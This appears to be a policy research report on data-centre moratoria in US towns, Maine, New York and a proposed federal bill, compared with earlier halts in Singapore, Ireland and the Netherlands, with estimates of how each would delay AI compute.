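Dollar values are a poor guide to computing power. The first report gives both a price and a size for two Virginia projects, $3 billion for 300 MW and $500 million for 50 MW, which is $10 billion per GW in each case. At that price, the $156 billion for 2025 would represent about 16 GW. That is as much as developers worldwide planned to open in 2026, according to the research firm Sightline Climate (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Some of the announced prices may include chips, in which case they represent far less capacity. The largest projects would also have taken many years to complete.

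Construction has held up much better than these totals imply. In the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of the year by only about 1% for data centres that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those that developers build and rent out.

Sightline was more pessimistic, expecting 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026 to be delayed. It counted only 5 GW under construction, mostly in the United States, according to Latitude Media. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that two companies alone were building more than that in the United States. SemiAnalysis sells its own forecasts, so it has an interest in discrediting others, but satellite images of building sites are better evidence than press releases.

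A steady forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about 2028 or 2029. A large data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so most of the proposals that towns reject today would have opened after 2026. Developers are still proposing replacements. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals worldwide in the first half of the year, each for more than 100 MW, and describes that number as historically high. Local opposition would substantially reduce later construction only if developers ran out of suitable sites with power, and the number of proposals alone can't show how close they are to doing so.

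### The November 2026 votes and Maine's veto

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Bonatesta (2026) lists the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

| Result | Measures | Where |
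|---|---|---|
| Full ban approved | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Partial ban approved | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Six-month moratorium approved | 3 | Maine |
| Other binding limits approved | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Binding proposals in favour of data centres rejected | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Advisory votes against data centres | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Extra review of new projects rejected | 1 | North Dakota |

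Some of the partial bans leave almost no room for AI data centres. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 MW. Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis, uses about 50 times as much for its computing equipment alone. Other measures provide for public votes. Grove City, Ohio, will require one for projects above certain sizes, and Janesville, Wisconsin, will hold one if developing a particular site would cost more than $450 million.

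The 40 to 1 margin in these contests overstates how hostile the country is to data centres. Local measures tend to reach the ballot where a proposal has already caused a dispute, and nine of these votes were only advisory. A ban also removes no capacity if nobody planned to build in the town. Still, the results give local officials elsewhere reason to expect trouble if they approve a project. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures decided earlier in 2026.

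State legislatures have found it harder to agree on a ban. Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development already under way at a former mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). The bill would have made Maine the first state with such a ban, but it would have had almost no effect on AI because less than 5 MW of data centres were planned in the whole state, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

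### Executive Order 62

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It applies to any data centre that uses, or could use, 50 MW or more. According to ISOC LIVE's clause-by-clause summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, buildings on the same or adjoining sites count together, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. Even the smallest of the five leading AI sites in the earlier table is more than 12 times the threshold.

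The pause covers permits from one state agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC). DEC must set aside applications to build or expand a covered data centre that require a discretionary permit, which officials grant or refuse on their own judgement. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) that DEC can still handle simple registrations and coverage under existing general permits. Towns and counties can also still issue their own permits. A project that needs nothing from DEC beyond a registration can therefore go ahead.

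The order lets DEC require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, think this clause gives the order much of its reach, because a developer can't avoid the pause by leaving the words "data centre" out of an application.

Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. So is Empire AI, a state-backed consortium for academic research.

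For projects already under review, the old rules apply if DEC declared the application complete before 14 July. Incomplete applications must wait. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that having started construction does not exempt a developer who still needs a permit. Kosek and Lee read the order as not affecting renewals of existing permits, but they advise builders to check that DEC agrees.

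The pause has no fixed end date. It lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a statewide study of the effects of data centres on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner found no deadline in the order. Kosek and Lee mention a twelve-month limit for the study but also call the one-year figure a target. ISOC LIVE's summary gives a twelve-month deadline only for a separate report on water use.

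Other clauses could make data centres more expensive after the pause ends. State agencies must consider setting up a fund for grid improvements that developers would pay into, help towns negotiate payments and local hiring, and work out how to charge data centres for the grid upgrades they require.

### The legislature's 20 MW bill

New York's legislature had passed its own moratorium on 4 June, six weeks before the order. The Responsible Data Center Development Act passed the Senate by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Its one-year pause was a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years, as WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports.

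| | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length of the pause | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
| Projects already under construction | Must wait if they need a permit and their application is incomplete | Exempt |
| Cost of serving data centres | Agencies must consider a fund | Regulators must create separate electricity and water rates |
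| Renewable energy and labour standards | No binding standards | Required for certain projects |

The bill covers smaller data centres and would make permanent changes, but its pause is less strict in some ways, since it has a fixed length and would exempt projects already under construction. The lower threshold makes little difference for AI, because either version would cover the largest training sites.

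On 2 December the bill was still on its way to Governor Hochul's desk, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. Her staff said an order was the quickest way to act while negotiations with the legislature continued, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

Davis Polk suggests that some developers could avoid the order by redesigning their projects to use less than 50 MW. Foley & Lardner warns that a later compromise on the unsigned bill might lower the threshold to 20 MW and catch those projects anyway.

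### How much capacity New York's pause removes

Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York's grid as of May 2026. That is about as much as Sightline expected to open in the whole United States that year. More than 8 GW of the requests arrived in 2025.

A place in the queue does not mean a project will be built. Developers and landowners often apply on the basis of rough power estimates, before they have financing or equipment. One developer may also apply in several places to see which can supply power first. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the total for all American queues at more than 1,000 GW, over 80 times the capacity Sightline expected to open in 2026.

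Figures from Texas indicate roughly how many requests are serious. By April 2026, the state's grid operator had received requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Data centres accounted for at least 87% of this, or about 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 13% of the data-centre total. If the same share applied in New York, about 1.5 GW of its queue would be real.

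Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) suggests a similar size, since $10 billion of development would be about 1 GW at the earlier price of $10 billion per GW.

Neither estimate is precise. New York may attract fewer speculative requests than Texas, so the table also includes a deliberately high case in which half the queue is real. The table assumes that the projects would have opened evenly over three years and that a one-year pause delays one year's worth of them. The last column uses the previous section's rule for converting lost compute into delay. It assumes that the world adds 16 GW in a year, that its stock of AI chips normally triples, and that none of the chips intended for New York go elsewhere.

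| Basis of the estimate | Real projects (GW) | Held up by a one-year pause (GW) | Share of US capacity expected in 2026 | Delay to AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of halted development | 1 | 0.3 | 3% | 5 days |
| Same share of real requests as in Texas | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 1 week |
| Half of all requests | 6 | 2 | 17% | 1 month |

Even these small delays are probably overestimates. Chips still seem scarcer than sites, so most chips intended for New York could go elsewhere. The order also exempts projects with complete applications and those that need no discretionary DEC permit. New York has not yet attracted the largest AI data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though more than 130 smaller or older facilities operate there.

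The pause could matter somewhat more if sites are scarcer than chips by 2028 or 2029, when many of the affected projects would have opened. But total construction will probably be larger by then, so New York's share would be smaller.

A pause in Texas would be far more serious, because so much of the country's planned capacity is there. In *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond cites a Texas moratorium of 3 August 2026, pending a state audit, as an example of the bans other states were considering or drafting.

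### The arguments over a pause

Supporters of New York's pause mainly want to protect residents from the costs of rapid construction. King (2026) reports in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul said "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" when signing the order. The environmental law group Earthjustice argues in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* that utilities may build power plants and lines for data centres that never open, and leave other customers to pay for them. Speculative requests therefore strengthen the case for protecting customers, though they weaken the claim that a pause would slow AI.

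A temporary halt also gives officials time to study many projects together. A single data centre might have an acceptable effect on a river or a power grid, while ten would not. State Assembly member Anna Kelles welcomed the order for this reason but also wants Hochul to sign the broader bill. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, she argues that data centres below 50 MW can still do significant harm, and that the state should require a separate rate for these customers instead of merely considering a fund.

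Opponents of the bans point to the investment a state gives up. Data centres bring construction work, some permanent jobs and property tax revenue, which a poor town may value more than a wealthy suburb does. Mills vetoed Maine's bill over such a local project. In New York, Hochul's political opponent Bruce Blakeman accused her of failing to work with local governments and business leaders, and promised to lower costs and create jobs instead.

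The open-ended pause also creates a problem for developers, who must sign contracts for land, power and equipment years in advance. Some will wait, but others will move to a state with clearer rules. New York could then lose the jobs and tax revenue while national demand for electricity stayed the same. A town that bans data centres faces the same risk if the developer moves to the next county, where the site may share the same grid and river.

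New York's pause can protect the state's water and its residents' electricity bills even if every cancelled project moves to Ohio or Virginia, but in that case it would do very little to slow AI. This is one reason a bill in Congress would stop construction nationwide.

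## What happened after Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands stopped data centres

Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands restricted new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Projects that already had permission went ahead, so capacity kept growing for years, and some of the blocked demand moved to other countries. The authorities wanted to protect electricity grids, land or climate targets, not to slow AI.

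| Place | Halt | Legal form | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 to 2022 | Government notice to the industry | Competitions for small amounts of capacity |
| Greater Dublin | From late 2021 | Regulator's criteria for new grid connections | New national rules in December 2025, but Dublin is still full |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | July 2019 to mid-2020 | Municipal planning decisions | Only in certain areas, with a cap on growth |
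| Netherlands | Nine months from February 2022 | National planning decision on the largest sites | Lasting ban outside two areas |

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centres. EDB, the country's economic development agency, explains that data centres use a lot of land, water and energy and add to carbon emissions. Companies still completed some existing projects and expansions during the pause, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

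Computer Weekly dates the end of Singapore's pause to January 2022. That July, the government opened a competition for new data centres rather than going back to considering every proposal. To win, a company had to propose an exceptionally efficient building and obtain a top-level green certificate, according to IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022). Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reports more than 20 bids. In July 2023 the government chose four winners, who shared about 80 MW.

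Singapore therefore made its first award of new capacity four years after the pause began. The 80 MW is about a fifteenth of what Colossus 2 now uses for its computing equipment, and Singapore already had more than 1.4 GW of data centres in 2024. A second competition, for 200 MW, ran until March 2026 and offered extra capacity to companies that used green energy, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*.

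Much of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across a causeway from Singapore. Market researchers counted about 10 MW of data centres there in 2021. By 2024 their count had passed 1 GW, more than twelve times the capacity Singapore had awarded, although companies were still planning or building much of the Johor total.

Singapore's pause was only one cause of this boom. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* also points to Singapore's scarce land, strict planning rules and construction costs, which were the world's second highest in 2025, after Tokyo's. Most of Johor's growth came after the pause formally ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere and Singapore was still rationing new capacity. Johor would probably have attracted some of these data centres anyway, but its growth shows how quickly a neighbour with land and power can outbuild a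 place that limits new data centres.

### The grid restriction around Dublin

Ireland limited data centres by restricting their connections to the electricity grid. On 23 November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), issued new connection criteria, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2024). Grid operators had to consider whether a site was in a congested area, could generate its own power and could use less when the grid was under strain. The CRU thought a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the law firm William Fry wrote in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria had the same effect in practice.

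EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, applied the criteria strictly. Just before Christmas it began telling developers that it would not connect new sites around Dublin until at least 2028. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reported in January 2022 that 65 of the country's 70 operating data centres were in the Dublin area. EirGrid ended talks on about 30 proposed projects, and Data Center Frontier's *Data Center Firms Feel the Business Impact of Dublin Power Constraints* describes a bankruptcy and a lawsuit that followed.

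Many developers already had signed connection agreements and could still build. When the CRU first proposed limits in 2021, EirGrid had agreed to connect data centres needing about 1.8 GW, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) gives a total of 2 GW. If the two figures are comparable, the amount under contract grew by only about a tenth. But data centres' electricity use nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, according to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office.

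| Year | Electricity used by Irish data centres (GWh) | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% |

Growth barely changed in the first year of the restriction and then slowed sharply. Other factors, such as more efficient equipment, could have contributed, but we would expect a delay of a year or two while developers complete older projects. Existing contracts still leave plenty of room for electricity use to grow. Data centres drew an average of about 875 MW in 2025, less than half of the 2 GW under contract. EirGrid expects them to use 14.6 terawatt-hours (TWh, or 1,000 GWh) in 2034, nearly twice the 2025 total.

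The figures cover every kind of data centre, so they don't show how much AI computing Ireland lost, but there are signs that it lost some. ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs* reports that in December 2024 a director at the data-centre company Digital Realty, standing in an empty hall, blamed the "power moratorium" for the company's difficulty in providing space for customers. Amazon's cloud customers have also had trouble renting AI chips in Dublin. According to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS restricts data center access in Ireland amid power concerns*, one customer told The Register that the sites there had no power to spare and that Amazon directed customers to Sweden and other parts of the EU.

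### Ireland's terms for new connections

The CRU replaced its 2021 criteria in December 2025. Under the new policy, a data centre with a connection of at least 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) must provide enough generation or storage nearby to cover its maximum demand. Within six years of switching on, it must also get at least 80% of its electricity each year from new renewable projects in Ireland. EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) calculates that a 100 MW data centre would need about 200 MW of wind turbines or 400 MW of solar panels, and somewhat more if the grid can't always take their output.

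These terms do not reopen Dublin to new data centres. When a fault occurs on a power line, nearby generators feed a surge of current into it, and circuit breakers must be strong enough to interrupt that surge. In parts of Dublin, the potential surge is already close to the limit. The generators that the new policy requires would increase it, so EirGrid treats the whole area as full until it has built more high-voltage lines.

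EirGrid says there is room for 150 to 300 MW in total around Galway, Limerick and Cork, but advises developers to assume that no connections will be available there until the mid-2030s. Companies have expressed interest in another 6 GW. An application can take up to 18 months to process, and EirGrid warns in *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) that a pending court case could change the rules. A restriction that developers expected to last until 2028 could therefore block most new projects for several years after that.

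Some of the affected companies looked abroad. Amazon and Microsoft put €2 billion of Irish expansion on hold in 2022. According to Engadget's *Microsoft and Amazon reportedly halt plans to build data centers in Ireland*, a source told The Times that Amazon was building in London instead and that Microsoft was considering London, Frankfurt and Madrid. But data centres had already taken so much of west London's grid capacity that officials were holding up new housing there.

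Amazon later planned to move existing work out of Dublin as well. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider and described by Cloud Computing News (2026) include plans to shift parts of its online shopping business to Frankfurt and Zaragoza. Some of these services would cost more to run there, because spreading them out makes the servers less efficient. Amazon confirmed the programme but said some details were wrong or out of date.

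### The Dutch halts

Amsterdam and its neighbour Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres in July 2019 to save land and grid capacity. Both used a preparatory decision, a Dutch planning measure that freezes applications while officials write new zoning rules. The halt ended as planned after about a year. Amsterdam then confined new data centres to certain areas, set efficiency standards and capped their growth at 670 megavolt-amperes by 2030.

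In February 2022 the Dutch national government used the same kind of decision to pause new hyperscale data centres, which it defined as sites larger than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 MW. The pause was due to last nine months and exempted two areas in the north, Eemshaven and Middenmeer, that already had such sites. The government later made the ban permanent everywhere else.

Meta dropped its plans for a very large data centre at Zeewolde that July, but the pause was probably not the main reason. The Dutch senate had already asked the government not to sell state land that Meta needed for the site.

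The national ban resembles the recent American proposals more closely than the other halts do, because it applies only to very large sites. It still allows smaller data centres, which can serve ordinary cloud customers but are of little use for the largest AI training runs.

### Why computing power can move

Users can reach a data centre over a network from almost anywhere. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), latency, the delay as data travels back and forth, matters little for most AI uses today. But traditional cloud companies often want a new data centre close to their existing ones because they constantly copy data between them, which partly explains why so many wanted to remain in Dublin. AI training should be easier to relocate than much of the work that Ireland turned away.

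Costs do little to prevent a move either. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building a data centre, and their prices are similar everywhere. How soon a site can start operating matters most. In the Carnegie model of a 100 MW American AI data centre, a one-year delay reduces the project's value by about $550 million, or 5.5%. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by less, $441 million. A company facing a one-year ban should therefore be willing to pay much more for power at a site that can open on time.

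Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated how long a large project typically takes in ten countries, from approval to the first running chips.

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The United States is the second most attractive of the ten countries in the model, after the United Arab Emirates (UAE). With an extra year of delay, it falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Small changes in building time can therefore redirect a lot of investment.

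The rankings are less certain than the general pattern. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre earns the same revenue wherever it is, and they rely partly on announced schedules. Their timelines also leave out early planning and land permits, which is when many local bans take effect. A developer that loses a site may have to repeat this stage elsewhere before the timeline in the table starts.

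### What gets in the way

Electricity is often the main obstacle to building data centres. ITPro's report on Amazon's difficulties in Europe cites an International Energy Agency estimate that planned data centres equal 130% of existing capacity, but power shortages and other delays will limit growth to about 70%. A project turned away from Dublin may therefore end up waiting for a grid connection in Frankfurt.

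Developers can avoid the queue and open a year or more sooner by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. But GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028, so few would be available if many projects relocated at once.

The Persian Gulf countries offer quick approvals and plenty of money, but less electricity than their reputation suggests. Together they generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, compared with about 4,300 TWh in the United States. Building there has also become more dangerous. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. In the Carnegie model, the UAE falls from first place to sixth if a long war delays construction by a year and raises insurance costs.

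Laws also restrict where computing work and chips can go. Privacy and data-sovereignty rules require some work to stay within a country, although they affect services that handle personal or government data more than the training of a general model. Export controls can keep chips out of a country. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Biden administration proposed a wider system that based each country's access partly on its security relationship with the United States.

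### Applying these cases to the United States

A halt in one American state, such as New York's, most closely resembles the earlier halts. Developers can move to another state without changing currency, federal law or chip supplier, and they already choose between states when picking sites. Judging by the Irish figures, even a strict limit on new permits would take a year or two to slow growth if it exempted projects already under way.

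A ban across the whole United States would be very different, because the country hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less computing power combined than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana.

If new data centres are distributed in the same way as existing AI compute and the United States stopped building, other countries would have to build four times as much as they had planned to make up the loss. If export controls also kept the chips out of China, the remaining countries would have to build nearly eight times as much as planned. Johor took about three years to reach just over 1 GW, including unfinished sites, while Sightline expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 alone.

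Other countries would build more if American demand suddenly arrived, and some could do so within two or three years. Canada, Finland and India look attractive in the Carnegie model partly because they have power or can build quickly. But the model covers only one 100 MW project at a time, so it can't be used to estimate how long Finland would take to connect 50 of them, or how prices would change if every developer wanted the same transformers and turbines.

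At first, relocation would therefore replace only part of the lost construction, but it would replace more the longer the ban lasted. Relocation also depends on American companies being free to send their chips abroad, and the bill in Congress would restrict this with an export ban.

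## The bill for a nationwide halt to AI data centres in the United States

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced it on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on 24 June. The bill has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president, but it would go much further than any state or local ban.

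The bill also has a different purpose, which is to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Most of the findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* are warnings about AI itself. They include technology executives' predictions of mass unemployment and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's statement that there is a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same operative provisions.

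### Which data centres the bill covers

Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two criteria. The first covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". The second covers any site of more than 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

The equipment test would cover nearly every large AI data centre, because a rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. It would also cover some sites that do no AI work, such as those housing large liquid-cooled supercomputers for weather forecasting. The purpose test has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't define "at scale", so an AI company couldn't be sure of avoiding the halt by building many 15 MW sites instead of one large one. Adjoining sites under common control count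 as a single data centre. The bill has no exemptions for hospitals, universities or the armed forces.

No construction or upgrading could "commence or proceed" once the bill became law, so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. New York's order spares projects with complete applications, and Ireland let developers with signed grid agreements keep building. That helps explain why Irish data centres' electricity use was still rising in 2025, four years after the restriction began. The national bill would stop growth much sooner.

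Existing data centres could keep running, but their owners might not be allowed to install new chips. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so the courts would probably have to decide what counts. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks as well as buildings, so filling an empty hall with new racks would probably break the law. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one looks more like repair. Swapping a working chip for a faster one is an upgrade in the ordinary sense, though a company might call it maintenance if the site used no more power.

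The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, jobs and finances. The report would not have to include the number of chips at a site or what its users do with them, which would be the most useful information for monitoring AI development.

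### What would end the halt

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth of AI companies with the public.

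Under the remaining conditions, data centres that companies build or upgrade afterwards must not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment. They must create union jobs and receive no government subsidy, and the communities they affect must have the power to reject them.

Some of these conditions would be almost impossible to satisfy literally. Any large building does some harm to the environment, and no government knows how to ensure that a new technology displaces nobody. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could decide that a modest law was good enough, or repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions.

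Companies can currently keep building data centres if Congress does nothing, but under the bill, doing nothing would prolong the halt. AI companies would then have a strong reason to accept safety laws they might otherwise oppose, and an equally strong reason to spend heavily on getting the halt repealed.

The condition on approving products may affect safety for longer than the halt, because it would continue after construction resumed. But the bill doesn't specify what the government would test for or how safe a product must be. The condition also covers only products that companies release, so a developer could still use a dangerous model internally, for example to do AI research, without approval.

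### The export ban and chips made abroad

American companies could avoid a domestic halt by sending their chips to other countries. The bill would therefore prohibit exporting chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without comparable laws, if they are for use in AI data centres or for training or running AI at scale.

At first, the export ban would probably apply to every country. Other countries would have to match the laws that would end the American halt, and the United States has not passed those laws itself. The European Union regulates AI, but it does not generally require government approval before release and has no law sharing out AI companies' wealth. Close allies such as Canada and Britain would lose access too. The export ban could also last much longer than the building halt, because it would continue for each country until it had comparable laws.

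The bill's export ban could apply to American chips that are already abroad if their owner sells them. The bill uses the definitions in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a "reexport" includes a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" is a change in who uses an item, or for what purpose, within one foreign country. This matters because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a ban that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss many of them.

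These definitions apply only to goods under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Since 2022 the department has used the rule to keep advanced AI chips out of China. TSMC depends on American manufacturing equipment, and chip designers depend on American design software, so the department could probably extend the rule to nearly all advanced chips made in Taiwan.

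The department would need to write that extension, however, because the existing rules apply only to certain chips, buyers and destinations. The bill orders the department to prohibit exports but doesn't specify how far the prohibition should reach into foreign supply chains. If the department read the order narrowly, Nvidia might still be able to ship chips directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Chips that Chinese companies design and make for themselves would be largely beyond the department's control, even if their factories use American machines.

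Another gap is that the ban covers hardware but not its use over a network. An American developer could still rent computing power from a foreign company that already had the chips.

### How much computing power a halt would remove

Chips are scarcer than sites today, but the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, so a national halt would make sites the limiting input. The table shows the effect on the world's compute in the first year. It assumes that compute would normally triple, that new chips would have gone to each country in proportion to its 2025 share, and that no other country passed similar laws. The last column shows the lost compute as lost time, using the conversion described earlier.

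| What happens during the halt | Shortfall in world compute after one year | Eventual delay to AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the chips meant for the United States go abroad | 25% | 3 months |
| None go abroad, but American owners may replace old chips | 39% | 5 months |
| None go abroad, and owners may not replace chips | 50% | 8 months |
| The export ban also stops deliveries to every country except China | 57% | 9 months |

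The second row shows how much depends on what "upgrading" means. Going by the growth of the largest sites, compute per megawatt rises by about 43% a year. If owners could replace all their chips, they could get that much more compute from the same buildings and power connections. This would be expensive, but plenty of new chips would be available because they couldn't be installed elsewhere.

Leading American developers could be delayed by more than these world averages. A company that had only American sites and could not increase its share of them would fall about twelve months behind, or eight if it could replace its chips. However, the richest developers could keep growing for a while by outbidding everyone else.

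A longer halt would cause a longer delay and could also damage the chip industry. If the halt had no end date, buyers would be much less willing to store chips, so chipmakers would postpone new factories.

### Support in Congress and the position of the administration

Sanders had called for a national moratorium in December 2025 and was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Amelia Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). When he and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

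Support has grown slowly since then. The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026) and 14 by late August, all Democrats (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026). Neither version had left committee by then. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

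Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which improved the bill's position. On 17 November, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members called for its passage outside the Capitol, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor.

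Frank Pallone of New Jersey may have more influence over the outcome. He is the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has primary responsibility for the House bill, and could become its chair in January. In June, he endorsed a national halt after about half a dozen towns in his district imposed moratoriums or rejected large projects. By July he had softened his position, telling Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that the committee would first try to pass rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and that a moratorium was a real possibility if that failed.

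Other senior Democrats were more doubtful that summer. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not endorsed a moratorium. Chuck Schumer, its leader in the Senate, said Democrats wanted data centres to pay their fair share, but "we have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Kathy Castor of Florida, another senior member of Pallone's committee, opposed stopping everything at once. *Daily on Energy* reported that after the elections Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, remained firmly against a pause (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

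A halt also has some Republican support. In November, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a data-centre moratorium and urged Republicans to act before they lost their Senate majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists several senators who might cooperate with Hawley, but most have backed only narrower measures. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoriums, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, wants one for Georgia. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, warns that a coalition demanding accountability is not necessarily prepared to stop construction nationally.

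Members of both parties seem more willing to make data centres pay for the electricity equipment they need. Greenwood (2026), in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a broad infrastructure bill that includes such a requirement. The bill would also speed up federal approval of energy projects, so the vote doesn't measure support for the requirement alone.

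Another bill, by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would stop new data centres of 20 MW or more from connecting to the grid, so they would need their own power source. That would delay some projects but let companies with enough money and equipment keep building. In *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that a moratorium bill would probably return in the new Congress but that its level of support was unclear.

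President Trump would probably veto the bill even if it passed both chambers. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) aims to speed up construction. In August 2026 Trump urged communities to "let Data Reign" and wrote that China "could not be happier" with the opposition to data centres, according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). He also called the pause in Texas a mistake. Vice President JD Vance emphasised China less and said developers should build power plants along with their data centres.

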